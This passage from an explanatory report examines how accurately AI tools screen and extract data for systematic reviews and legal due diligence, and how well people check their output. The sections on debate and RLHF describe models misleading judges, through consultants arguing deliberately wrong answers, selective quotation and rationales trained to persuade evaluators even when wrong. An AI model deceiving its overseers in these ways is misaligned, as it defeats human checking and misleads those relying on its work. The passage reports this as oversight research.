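Confidentiality is probably the main obstacle. Parties to a deal normally agree not to disclose what is in the data room, and law firms' duties to their clients and insurers discourage them from publicising mistakes. The Redgrave researchers could use a public archive created by the opioid litigation, but no comparable archive of complete data rooms seems to exist.

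CUAD avoids the problem by using public filings, which makes its contracts less typical. Companies generally file agreements that are important to investors, usually as clean text. A real data room also contains poor scans, unsigned drafts and routine leases. Models may also have seen the public filings during training, which could make them score higher on CUAD than they would on private contracts.

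Mistakes in deals also take a long time to surface. A missed most-favored-nation clause might cause no trouble until another customer gets a better offer, and a missed consent requirement may never matter if the other party doesn't object. If a dispute follows, the parties may settle it privately. Unlike in discovery, no opposing party can ask for recall figures during the review.

After a deal closes, a law firm could run a useful test by having an AI tool read the old data room. Lawyers who had not worked on the deal would then compare the tool's findings with the original report and check each difference against the documents. They would also need to read a random sample of the contracts for which neither the tool nor the original reviewers had reported anything. The firm could publish the number of errors of each kind without releasing any contracts.

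## Studies of AI screening and data extraction in systematic reviews

Unlike due diligence, a finished systematic review produces a public list of included studies. Researchers can run an AI tool on the same search results and compare its selections with that list. This design allows large, cheap tests, but it treats the original reviewers' choices as correct, and they may have missed studies. Other researchers test the tool during a review that is still under way, alongside people doing the same work as usual. These live studies are slower and much rarer, but they show how a tool performs when a real team uses it.

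### otto-SR's rerun of twelve Cochrane reviews

The otto-SR system, developed by Christian Cao's team at the University of Toronto, has some of the highest scores on finished reviews. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, it uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for data extraction, both since surpassed by newer models. The latest version of the team's preprint, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, describes tests comparing the system with graduate-level researchers on both tasks.

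The screening test used 32,357 records from five published reviews. A decision counted as correct if it matched what the original authors had decided after reading the full texts. The extraction test covered 4,495 data points from 495 studies. Blinded adjudicators checked the original reviews' data to determine the correct values.

| | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Screening: recall | 96.7% | 81.7% |
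| Screening: specificity | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extraction: accuracy | 93.1% | 79.7% |

Specificity is the share of irrelevant records that the screener rejects. Suppose a review has 5,772 records, the average that Scotti and colleagues found, and 50 of them are relevant. At these rates, otto-SR would miss about 2 relevant studies and let through about 120 irrelevant ones, while the human researchers would miss about 9 and let through about 109.

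The researchers probably scored lower partly because of reasonable disagreement, since the test compared their decisions with another team's. But otto-SR was scored the same way, so its 15-point lead in recall is still impressive.

Cao's team then had otto-SR reproduce and update the main analyses of all 12 Cochrane reviews in one issue, which together had 146,276 search results. Otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Two people reviewed every discrepancy between otto-SR and the originals.

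When otto-SR accepted a study that the original authors had rejected, the screening test counted this as an error, whereas the Cochrane rerun counted it as a discovery if the human reviewers judged the study eligible. If Cochrane's authors overlooked many studies, the five reviews in the screening test probably missed some too, and some of otto-SR's apparent errors may have been correct.

Like the Redgrave expert's second review, these checks could not reveal eligible studies that otto-SR and the original authors had both rejected. The preprint's abstract describes the adjudication of extracted data as blinded, but not the Cochrane checks, so the two people may have known which studies otto-SR had proposed.

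otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of 0 studies per review, with an interquartile range of 0 to 0.25. For 12 reviews, the most common way of calculating quartiles gives 0.25 only if nine reviews lost nothing and the other three lost at least one study each. The median therefore hides the reviews where a loss occurred.

The extra studies were also unevenly spread. The first version of the abstract, which rvallee copied to an online forum in 2025, gives a median of 2 studies per review that the original authors had probably missed. The 50 extra studies average about 4 for each of the 12 reviews, so a few reviews must account for many of them. Some of the extra studies may also be newer than the original reviews, since the team updated the reviews as well as repeating them.

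With the new studies and data, a result became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one. Two people had verified the screening and extraction behind these analyses, so the changes reflect both otto-SR's work and theirs.

In a May 2026 conference abstract, Cao went further, describing "superhuman performance" and saying that otto-SR had done about 12 work-years of reviewing in two days. Bann, Lowther and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why can't epidemiology be automated (yet)?* that this figure assumes one year per review. A year per review also covers planning and writing, and the two days presumably exclude the time people spent on the discrepancies. The team's latest preprint abstract leaves out both claims and describes the models' performance as "high".

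Few outsiders have been able to examine the tool. The librarian who wrote UBC Wiki's entry declined to assess it in July 2025 because they had no access to it, and its developers had still not released it publicly in 2026. Most other published criticism concerns AI review tools in general. In The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*, the librarian Margaret Foster warns that these tools give users a false sense of having searched everything, because they cannot reach all the databases. A tool that screens the results of a review team's own search avoids part of this problem, but it cannot find studies that the search missed.

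### How much one missed study can matter

A result can gain or lose statistical significance because of a large change in the evidence or a tiny one. Review authors usually pool trials by giving each one a weight. In the simplest method, the weight is 1 divided by the square of the trial's standard error, so precise trials count for more. If a review has missed a trial, adding it changes the result as follows:

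Change in pooled result = missed trial's share of the total weight × (missed trial's result − pooled result without it)

Suppose a team has pooled several trials and found that a drug lowers blood pressure by 4.0 units, with a standard error of 1.5. The 95% interval runs from 1.1 to 6.9, which excludes zero, so the result is statistically significant. The table shows what would happen if the team added a trial it had missed, either a small one with a standard error of 5 or a large one with a standard error of 1.5.

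| Result without the missed trial | Missed trial | Its share of the weight | Result with the missed trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (1.1 to 6.9) | Small, found no effect | 8% | 3.7 (0.9 to 6.5) |
| 4.0 (1.1 to 6.9) | Large, found the same effect | 50% | 4.0 (1.9 to 6.1) |
| 4.0 (1.1 to 6.9) | Large, found no effect | 50% | 2.0 (−0.1 to 4.1) |
| 3.0 (0.1 to 5.9) | Small, found no effect | 8% | 2.8 (−0.1 to 5.6) |

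Missing the small trial makes little difference to the first result. Missing a large trial that agrees with the others makes the estimate less certain but doesn't change it. But if the large trial found no effect, leaving it out doubles the drug's apparent benefit.

In the last row, the small trial removes statistical significance but moves the estimate by only about a quarter of a unit, which would give a doctor no reason to treat patients differently. The three Cochrane results that changed under otto-SR could be like this or like the large trial in the third row, and counting changes in significance doesn't show which.

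Many reviews use a random-effects model, which allows a drug's true effect to differ between trials. It weights trials more equally, so missing a small trial matters more than it does here.

Extraction errors can do even more damage. Reviewers sometimes record a standard error as a standard deviation, which is ten times larger in a group of 100 patients. In a small trial with 100 patients in each group, this mistake would give the trial 100 times its proper weight. In the first row, the trial's share would jump from 8% to 90%, and the pooled benefit would fall from 4.0 units to 0.4, which is further from the correct result than if the review had missed the trial altogether.

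### Studies that GPT-5 ranked near the bottom

Another test on finished reviews produced a much less favourable result. Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, repeated the searches from 25 recent Cochrane reviews. They then had the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Thinking rank 144,120 abstracts by how likely each was to belong in its review. The prompt contained the review's criteria and one included study as an example.

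Sung and colleagues decided in advance to call a tool highly useful if it placed every included study in the top 500 or the top 15% of its ranking. GPT-5's top 15% included only 79% of the papers reporting a trial's main results and 65% of the supplementary papers, such as protocols and subgroup analyses. People would have had to read 89% of the abstracts to reach the last main-results paper, and 96% to reach the last supplementary one.

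Sung and colleagues also tested ASReview, a tool that uses active learning, on ten of the reviews and stopped after 500 abstracts in each. By then it had found 89% of the included papers but had not yet found the other 46. That is a fairly good result for reading at most 5,000 of 80,298 abstracts, about 6%. They acknowledge that reading somewhat further might have turned up the rest.

These findings are compatible with otto-SR's high recall, partly because a single hard-to-identify study can determine how far someone must read to find them all. Suppose a tool puts 97 of 100 relevant studies in the top 5% of its ranking and scatters the other three at random through the remaining records. Recall after the top 5% is 97%, but someone who wants all 100 studies would have to read about 76% of the records on average.

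This does not explain the whole difference, because GPT-5's recall in the top 15% was also well below otto-SR's. Cao's team built a workflow specifically for reviews, whereas Sung and colleagues ranked abstracts with a single prompt and accept that a better one might have helped. Sung and colleagues also counted each publication separately. A team that finds a trial's main report would normally look for its protocol and follow-up papers, so a low-ranked protocol seldom means the trial is missed. The two tests also used different reviews, and some topics are harder to screen than others.

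Sung and colleagues conclude that people still need to review every abstract. That follows if a review must find every eligible study, but people do not meet this standard either. In the otto-SR test, the human reviewers missed 18% of the studies included in the original reviews. Sung and colleagues could not detect such errors because they treated the published lists of included studies as complete.

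A tool can also achieve high recall by rejecting very little. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* describes a two-year programme that tested AI on finished reviews. When GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2024, screened full texts, its recall was at least 99%, but its specificity was only 6% to 22%. It kept 78 to 94 of every 100 ineligible papers, so people would still have had to read most of them. The researchers had set it up to favour recall. otto-SR's results are more useful because its recall and specificity were both high.

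### Missing safeguards in 229 evaluations

Most researchers who test language models on systematic reviews do not report enough for a reader to judge the scores. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues examined 229 such studies, covering 440 tasks, from a search up to December 2025. They scored each study from 0 to 1 on how completely it reported its methods. The average was 0.52 overall, but only 0.30 for details of the model and 0.12 for information about a protocol. A reader may therefore be unable to tell exactly which model the researchers tested, or whether they chose their measures before seeing the results.

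The most serious gap is the lack of reported safeguards for the test data. Researchers usually try several prompts before settling on one. If they try them on the records they later use for the final score, they will tend to choose a prompt that happens to suit those records. They can prevent this by locking the test set, which means not using it until they have fixed the prompt. Lai and colleagues found no report of this precaution for 439 of the 440 tasks (99.8%).

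A researcher who tries 20 prompts on the same 50 relevant studies and reports only the best score can overstate recall. If each prompt would find 90% of relevant studies in the long run, and the prompts made independent errors, the best would usually find 48 or 49 of the 50, an apparent recall of 96% to 98%. Real prompts tend to miss the same difficult studies, so the exaggeration would normally be smaller. Some researchers may also have locked their test sets without mentioning it.

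Like CUAD's contracts, Cochrane's lists of included studies are public, so a model may have seen them during training. This could raise a tool's recall on the studies already in a review. It is less likely to explain the extra studies that otto-SR found, because the published lists did not contain them.

Researchers claimed that the models outperformed a comparator for 64.8% of the tasks and were ready for practical use for 47.5%, although they nearly always qualified the claim about readiness. Lai and colleagues argue that the field needs better reporting and clearer safeguards before anyone can recommend these models for routine use. One of their co-authors, Cao, develops such a tool.

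### Where models and human screeners disagree

Average scores show little about which studies a model is likely to miss, so Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) examined individual disagreements in six software-engineering reviews in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*. They compared human decisions on 1,044 papers with those of GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, adding Claude Haiku 4.5 in one review. Newer models have since surpassed all three. A model rejected a paper that people had kept in 49 of the 108 disagreements, and kept one that people had rejected in the other 59.

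In roughly a third of the disagreements, a model had misidentified the paper's topic. Others arose because it was unclear what a term covered. One model rejected a study at Volvo Trucks because it classified the company as outside the software industry, while the researcher included any company that develops software.

People and models also handled vague abstracts differently. One abstract on estimating the work in software projects did not mention expert judgement, the subject of the review. The human reviewers kept the paper in case the full text did, but a model rejected it. Models could also accept irrelevant papers that contained a keyword from the review's topic. In a review of women's participation in open-source software, one model accepted a paper about managing diabetes because it mentioned open-source software for delivering insulin.

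A team can easily fix some of these problems by defining "software industry" in its instructions and telling the model to keep any paper it cannot confidently reject. Mäntylä and colleagues also recommend running several models and focusing human checks on borderline papers, though they have not yet tested whether this works.

The rule for combining models can matter more than the choice of models. In the review about the software industry, 43 papers passed when all three models had to agree, while the human reviewer accepted 33. If approval from either Gemini or GPT-4.1 mini had been enough, 228 would have passed. Gemini treated almost any reference to industrial relevance as evidence that the study had taken place in the software industry.

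Mäntylä and colleagues attributed only five disagreements to human error. They were mostly judging their own teams' decisions, so the true number may be higher.

### Different answers from the same model

A systematic review's methods should be repeatable, but a language model can give different answers to the same question. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata (2026) ran 12 older models five times each on 518 papers from two software-engineering reviews. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero.

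Several models had the same accuracy every time, but others varied. GPT-4o's accuracy on the smaller review had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, or about three or four of the review's 126 papers. That might not matter in a large review, but it could matter if one of those papers reported the largest trial.

Accuracy varied much more between the two reviews than between runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified about 70% of the papers correctly in one review, ranking ninth of the 12 models, and 83% in the other, ranking second. As in document review, a good score on one collection is a poor guide to the score on the next. The language models had no consistent advantage over older kinds of classifier that Hida and colleagues trained on 50 papers from each review.

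Models may also change over longer periods. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a protocol from June, describes a plan to have Claude Sonnet 4.6 extract data from the same 25 trials at the start, a week later and a month later. The researchers will also test whether the model can find and correct its own mistakes.

### Data extraction in live reviews

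Omission is a problem in data extraction as well as screening. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found that the models it tested were highly precise but often left out key information. Prompts written for the particular task raised recall by up to 15%.

The two-year programme had a similar result with o3-mini. Nearly all the data the model extracted were correct, but it extracted only 85% to 98% of what it should have, depending on the review. It left out more when a study had several subgroups, a lot of data or results that were not statistically significant. The last of these is particularly worrying because, if a tool tends to omit results that show little effect, its errors will not cancel out and the pooled estimate will make treatments look better than they are.

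*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) tested data extraction in six reviews that were still in progress. It compared extraction by Claude, verified by a person, with extraction done entirely by people. Adjudicators assessed the results without knowing which process had produced each answer. The study covered 9,341 pieces of data from 63 studies and used Claude 2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, all long superseded.

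| | Claude, then a human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Recall | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Share of extracted data that was correct | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Errors of any kind | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors (95% interval) | 2.5% (2.2–2.8%) | 2.7% (2.4–3.1%) |

The AI-assisted process made fewer errors overall, but the difference in major errors is small enough to be due to chance. Missing data was the most common error in both processes. With about 148 pieces of data per study, the AI-assisted process made nearly four major errors per study (2.5%), and the human-only process made about as many.

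The two processes gave matching answers for 77.2% of the data and different answers for the other 22.8%, but their error rates add up to only 20%. The adjudicators must therefore have accepted two different answers for at least 2.8% of the data. Two readers can describe the same treatment or patient group differently and both be correct. Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge that classifying errors required subjective judgement.

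The AI-assisted process saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although the researchers had trouble tracking time consistently. Replacing the first human extractor with even these early models caused no obvious loss of quality. However, a person had checked Claude's work before the adjudicators saw it, so these figures do not measure how accurate the model would have been alone.

### Cochrane's CESAR study

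Cochrane is now running a broader live study called CESAR, which covers abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026) set out the design in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*. They modelled it on platform trials, which researchers used during the pandemic to compare several treatments with one control group. Researchers can drop a treatment that performs badly and add a new one without restarting the trial. This suits AI tools, which may be out of date by the time a conventional study ends.

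Gartlehner's slides, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, describe a plan to include 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. The researchers allocate the AI tools by block randomisation, which assigns them by chance in balanced numbers, so nobody can give the easier reviews to a favoured tool. They then compare the usual human process with AI-assisted and fully automated versions of each task.

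The study starts with two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, so each will probably handle only five to eight reviews. The reviews are also a convenience sample, chosen for practical reasons, so they may not be typical. Gartlehner describes the statistical analysis as exploratory.

The researchers measure stability by running each fully automated task ten times in one day and comparing the recall. Keeping the runs to one day makes a software update less likely to affect the comparison, but the result will not show whether the tool performs the same way a month later.

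In CESAR, the researchers stop using a tool for a task if it crosses either of the fixed limits below.

| Measure | Stop if the estimate is | Stop if the upper end of the 95% interval is |
|---|---|---|
| Recall in screening | below 80% | below 95% |
| Specificity in full-text screening | below 50% | below 60% |
| Recall in data extraction | below 90% | below 98% |
| Major errors in data extraction | above 3% | above 2.5% |

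Gartlehner acknowledges in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?* that there is no agreed standard for how good an AI tool should be. The researchers based the recall limits on Flemyng's survey of people in the field. Three quarters of respondents expected recall above the lower limit, and a quarter expected recall above the higher one. For major errors, the researchers used the results of the 2025 extraction study.

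These expectations are higher than what people achieved in that study. If CESAR measures recall the same way, human-only extraction would miss the 90% limit with recall of 86.5%, and the AI-assisted process would narrowly miss it at 89.4%. The limits could therefore rule out a tool that does better than the people it would replace. The direct comparison with human reviewers will be at least as important as the limits.

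Small numbers could also lead to wrong decisions. Suppose an interim analysis includes only 20 relevant studies. The researchers would drop a tool that finds 16 of them, because the upper end of its 95% interval is about 94%, but they would keep one that finds 17. A tool that finds 90% of relevant studies in the long run would therefore be dropped about 13% of the time, and one that finds only 80% would be kept about 41% of the time. Combining results from several reviews would reduce both risks.

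The most valuable part of CESAR may be how it grades errors. A major error substantially compromises the data and could lead to wrong conclusions if nobody corrects it. A moderate error may affect interpretation of the data but does not lead to a wrong conclusion, and an inconsequential difference probably affects neither interpretation nor conclusions. The researchers will also examine how errors change the pooled results and the ratings of how certain the evidence is. Gartlehner calls this the first study designed to quantify those effects. otto-SR's rerun of Cochrane reviews showed how a tool's discoveries changed results after people had checked them, while CESAR should show how much harm uncorrected mistakes would do.

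Gartlehner declares an institutional conflict of interest. He works with RTI International, a research institute that invested in Nested Knowledge in 2024 and helped fund the 2025 extraction study. He reports no personal ties to either tool and does not use them in his own reviews. Random allocation and published limits leave less room for favouritism, but grading the errors still requires judgement, so it would help if the graders did not know which tool made each one.

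Cochrane chose the two tools from 48 submissions, using information from the developers rather than its own trials. It considered only tools with public validation studies and excluded any that carry out several tasks without human oversight. otto-SR reached the final nine and scored 7 out of 10 for following the RAISE guidance on responsible use, compared with 8 for Nested Knowledge and 6 for Laser AI. Slides published by the National Academies describe Laser AI as "not positioned as a fully automated reviewer", so a poor result in CESAR's fully automated tests would be weak evidence of how well it works when used as its developers intend.

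Cochrane planned interim analyses for mid-2026 and results for later in the year. Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner wrote about the study in October in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (2026), but a full report with error rates does not appear to be public yet.

Cochrane's new editor-in-chief writes in *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews*, a 2026 Nature column, that the AI tools Cochrane is evaluating have so far made each review take longer than it would by hand. Both the tools and their users need long training before the results are reliable. This may be compatible with the saving of 41 minutes per study that Gartlehner and colleagues reported in 2025. Their six reviews contained about ten studies each, so the tool saved roughly seven hours per review, and learning a new system could easily take longer than that. A team that used the same tool for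 several reviews might eventually recover the time spent learning it.

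## Experiments on checking AI's labels and summaries

When Gartlehner and colleagues tested data extraction in live reviews, the person checking Claude's work could open the original trial reports. A lawyer checking thousands of labels usually has less information, perhaps a recommendation, a short rationale and a few quotations from a document the lawyer has not read. AI safety researchers have studied an extreme version, in which the checker is not allowed to read the text.

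### Judging a story without reading it

These researchers expect that people will one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A simple way to imitate that gap is to give the advisers a long story that the judge can't read. Most of the experiments use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, and focus on questions that most people get wrong after 45 seconds with the text but right with unlimited time.

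The first attempts used debate and failed. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) reports that people who saw an argument for the right answer and another for a wrong one did no better than people who saw neither. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, which did not help either.

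Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let the exchange continue until the judge was ready to decide. They used science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words, and most of their debaters came from New York University's debate team. Each debate went as follows:

1. The judge sees a question and two possible answers, one of them correct, and records how likely each seems.
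2. Two debaters who have read the story each defend one answer. They write their opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. Each debater can include up to 250 characters of quotation per turn. The software highlights genuine quotations, so the judge knows that these words are in the story. Everything else could be false.
4. The judge comments or asks questions, updates the probabilities, and either stops or pays a small penalty for another round.

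A scoring rule rewarded judges for stating their real level of confidence:

Score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who gives the correct answer a probability of 90% after two extra rounds scores about −0.25. A judge who gives it only 10% after the same two rounds scores −3.4, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. A judge who stops immediately and gives each answer 50% scores −1.

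For comparison, the researchers ran a setup they call consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. This is closer to ordinary delegated reading, in which only one reader reports on the text.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Their software compared each quotation with the story and told the judge whether it matched. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer in each project.

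| Experiment | Judge | Who had read the story | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language model | GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 76% |

Without an adviser, Khan's human judges scored 60% and the model judges 48%, where guessing would give 50%. Michael and colleagues estimate that a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5% on their questions, because some were flawed. Their human debaters therefore brought judges fairly close to that maximum while revealing an average of only 3.5% of the story.

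A single adviser was much less useful. Human consultants who had to defend the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Under the scoring rule, the average judge of a human consultancy would have scored higher by immediately answering 50/50. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the mistaken judgments from consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In mistaken judgments from debates, the most common problem was that the honest debater overlooked useful evidence (46%). Judges also stopped too early in about a third of the debates they got wrong.

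Debate brought no gain with GPT-4 in the 2023 experiment, partly because the model argued badly. About 35% of the material it quoted in debates had already been quoted, compared with 3% for people. Khan and colleagues got better arguments by generating 16 candidates for each one and having a model pick the most persuasive. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

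These percentages do not predict how often a lawyer would accept a wrong label. The consultants were wrong half the time by design and argued to win, whereas a commercial review tool is right more often and is not instructed to deceive anyone. The comparison still suggests that a checker who can't read the text gains a lot from a second reader with a reason to look for what the first one left out.

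### What later debate experiments found

Newer work partly supports this, although the main experiments of 2025 and 2026 did not hide a text from the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges on ten scientific and technological topics that few of them knew well. About half began with a false belief. After the judges read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy did not really change (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

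The improvement is probably real, but the final score is poor. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which would give the final score a 95% interval of about 47% to 67%. These judges may therefore have done no better than chance after the debate.

Results for model judges are less consistent. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after debates in one set of tests, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. People judged better than models in Khan's experiments. But *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that models imitating particular kinds of people judged disputed factual claims with 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for people.

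*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the advantage of debate in the story experiments weakens when the judge can see the passage. The benefit may therefore have come more from debaters retrieving evidence than from better reasoning by the judge. That would make debate less useful for supervising a system cleverer than its judge, but it suits delegated reading quite well, because the decisive clause is already in the data room and the buyer's lawyers mainly need someone to find it.

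### A genuine quotation with the wrong conclusion

Consultants in the 2023 experiment quoted more of the story per round than debaters did, an average of 402 characters against 362. The software had confirmed that all the quotations appeared in the story, but judges were still less accurate with consultants than with debaters. The check did not control which passages an adviser chose to quote.

Suppose a buyer asks whether a supplier's liability is capped. The model answers yes and quotes clause 9 of the contract:

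> The Supplier's total liability under this Agreement shall not exceed £500,000.

The quotation is accurate, and a lawyer who turns to the cited page will find it. Forty pages later, clause 22 reads:

> Clause 9 does not apply to losses arising from a breach of clause 16.

Clause 16 covers data protection. If the supplier holds medical records for two million patients, its largest risk has no cap. A quotation check like LEXI's would pass the answer, and so would a lawyer who read only the highlighted sentence. In a debate, the opposing side would have a strong reason to quote clause 22.

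In a systematic review, a model might likewise accurately quote an abstract's statement that a treatment reduced deaths, but miss a later paragraph explaining that the difference disappeared when the researchers corrected an error in assigning patients.

In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) measured how often models quote the right passages. They asked models to extract the text relevant to a query from Wikipedia articles in which people had already highlighted all of it. GPT-4.1 mini copied faithfully. On one of the two test sets, 89% of its extracts contained fewer than 100 characters that were not in the article. But people had highlighted only 53% to 62% of the text it extracted, depending on the test set and the examples in the prompt. The model found 67% to 84% of the highlighted text.

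Some of that gap must come from reasonable disagreement about where a relevant passage begins and ends, and newer models have replaced GPT-4.1 mini. In a result directly relevant to the liability example, the model's precision with one set of prompts averaged 62% when the relevant text was in one place and 50% when it was in several.

A simple text search can partly fix this problem. After a model quotes clause 9, software can search the rest of the contract for other mentions of "clause 9" and show those sentences next to the quotation. This would catch clause 22 but miss an exception that overrides "any limit on liability in this Agreement" without giving a clause number, so the lawyer would also need to search for phrases like that.

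### How well people catch AI's mistakes

In most real reviews the checker can open the document. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in a randomised experiment, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. They gave 66 law students debt-collection cases from Los Angeles, with files averaging about 55 pages. A default judgment is a ruling against a defendant who has not responded. Before granting one, the court has to check that the creditor's documents meet a list of legal requirements.

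Students did half of the experiment's case reviews alone. For the other half, students also saw recommendations from a tool built on GPT-4.1, now an old model. The tool marked whether the case met each requirement, gave an explanation, and quoted the relevant lines or tables, which software had first located in the file. The researchers compared the students' decisions with the majority view of three trained annotators.

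The table covers 204 case reviews per group. The last two rows are counts calculated from the published rates.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy per requirement | 88% | 94% |
| Average time per requirement | 49 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Defects found, out of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| False alarms, on the five requirements with any defects | about 130 | about 70 |

The tool saved about a minute and a half per case, and most of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. It helped most with requirements that took a lot of searching, such as checking whether the evidence supported the amount of the debt, where students made 62% fewer errors. It barely changed their accuracy when they compared the sums in two short documents. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for tasks in which people can verify an answer faster than they can find it.

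The tool improved the students' work considerably. Students corrected most of its mistakes, but they accepted some in cases that unaided students had judged correctly. The tool alone was about 93% accurate, and having students check it added only about one percentage point, which the researchers did not show to be statistically significant.

The students' confidence rose by only 2.2 points on a 100-point scale, which could be due to chance, so the tool did more than make them feel surer. But the experiment cannot show that the citations were responsible, because every student who saw a recommendation also saw its citations. Testing this would have required a third group that saw recommendations without citations.

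Real court staff might also behave differently. They have more experience than the students but only about four minutes per case, while the students had up to ten. In the researchers' audit, the court had granted all 92 requests for default judgment, including six with defects serious enough that they should have prevented judgment. A good tool could help such hurried reviewers more than it helped the students, but they might also be quicker to accept its mistakes.

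*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes people accept an AI system's mistakes. The researchers recruited 2,784 people online to check carbon-emission figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports, a task much like data extraction for a systematic review. The researchers controlled the suggested figures, so they knew which ones were wrong. They randomly varied whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong, whether people had to correct the errors they flagged, and whether accurate work earned a bonus.

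People who had to supply corrections made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. Bonuses had no consistent effect. Sceptics of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts. Attitude to AI, which the researchers had measured in a separate survey at least a week earlier, was the best predictor of performance.

Many review tools probably create this problem by accident. If a lawyer can accept an answer with one click but has to find the right clause, copy it and write a reason to change the answer, agreeing is easier. Letting the lawyer mark an answer as doubtful with one click, and having someone else correct it, would reduce the pressure to agree. The finding about attitudes is harder to use, since a firm can hardly choose reviewers for their dislike of the tool.

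Professional reviewers might be more careful than online workers because they have more at stake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which cites the same experiment, notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

### Rationales, trust and feedback

Unlike a citation, a rationale can persuade a checker without sending them back to the source. This is why it was hard to interpret the result when Redgrave's expert changed ten of his calls after reading aiR's reasoning. Worledge and colleagues cite several experiments in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong recommendations. Explanations that help people check the evidence can reduce that reliance. Worledge and colleagues also cite research showing that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

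A well-written rationale is weak evidence that a model's label is correct, because training may make rationales less trustworthy. Developers train many models partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that this can teach a model to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when it is wrong. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, correctness increased while human approval rose only slightly or fell.

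Lawyers might learn from experience when to trust a tool. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do this, using questions about science, logic and probability. Participants answered each question, discussed some of them with an AI assistant, and could then change their answers. Unknown to the participants, the assistant always argued for the correct answer with some of them and always for the wrong answer with others.

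When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they became much better at telling the reliable assistant from the unreliable one. The reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. When they did not learn the correct answers, the reliable assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, so they had not learned which assistant to trust after five conversations.

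These participants were answering puzzles, and a lawyer with a document open has a better chance of noticing a mistake. But lawyers rarely discover omissions, so their trust in a tool would rest mostly on the errors that are easiest to see. Reading a random sample of the documents the tool set aside gives them feedback on omissions, which is a reason to keep sampling even after the tool has passed its first few tests.

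### Summaries that claim too much

A summary can mislead by omission even if every sentence resembles one in the source. Suppose a trial found that a drug reduced pain over six weeks in 60 adults with severe arthritis, and the summary reads "the drug reduces arthritis pain". The model has invented no fact, but leaving out the number of patients, the severity and the six weeks has turned a narrow finding into a general one.

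*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the texts did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation as human-written ones. Newer models have since replaced all ten, so the rates may be out of date. However, the newer models in the test tended to do worse than the older ones, so it would be unwise to assume that their replacements have solved the problem.

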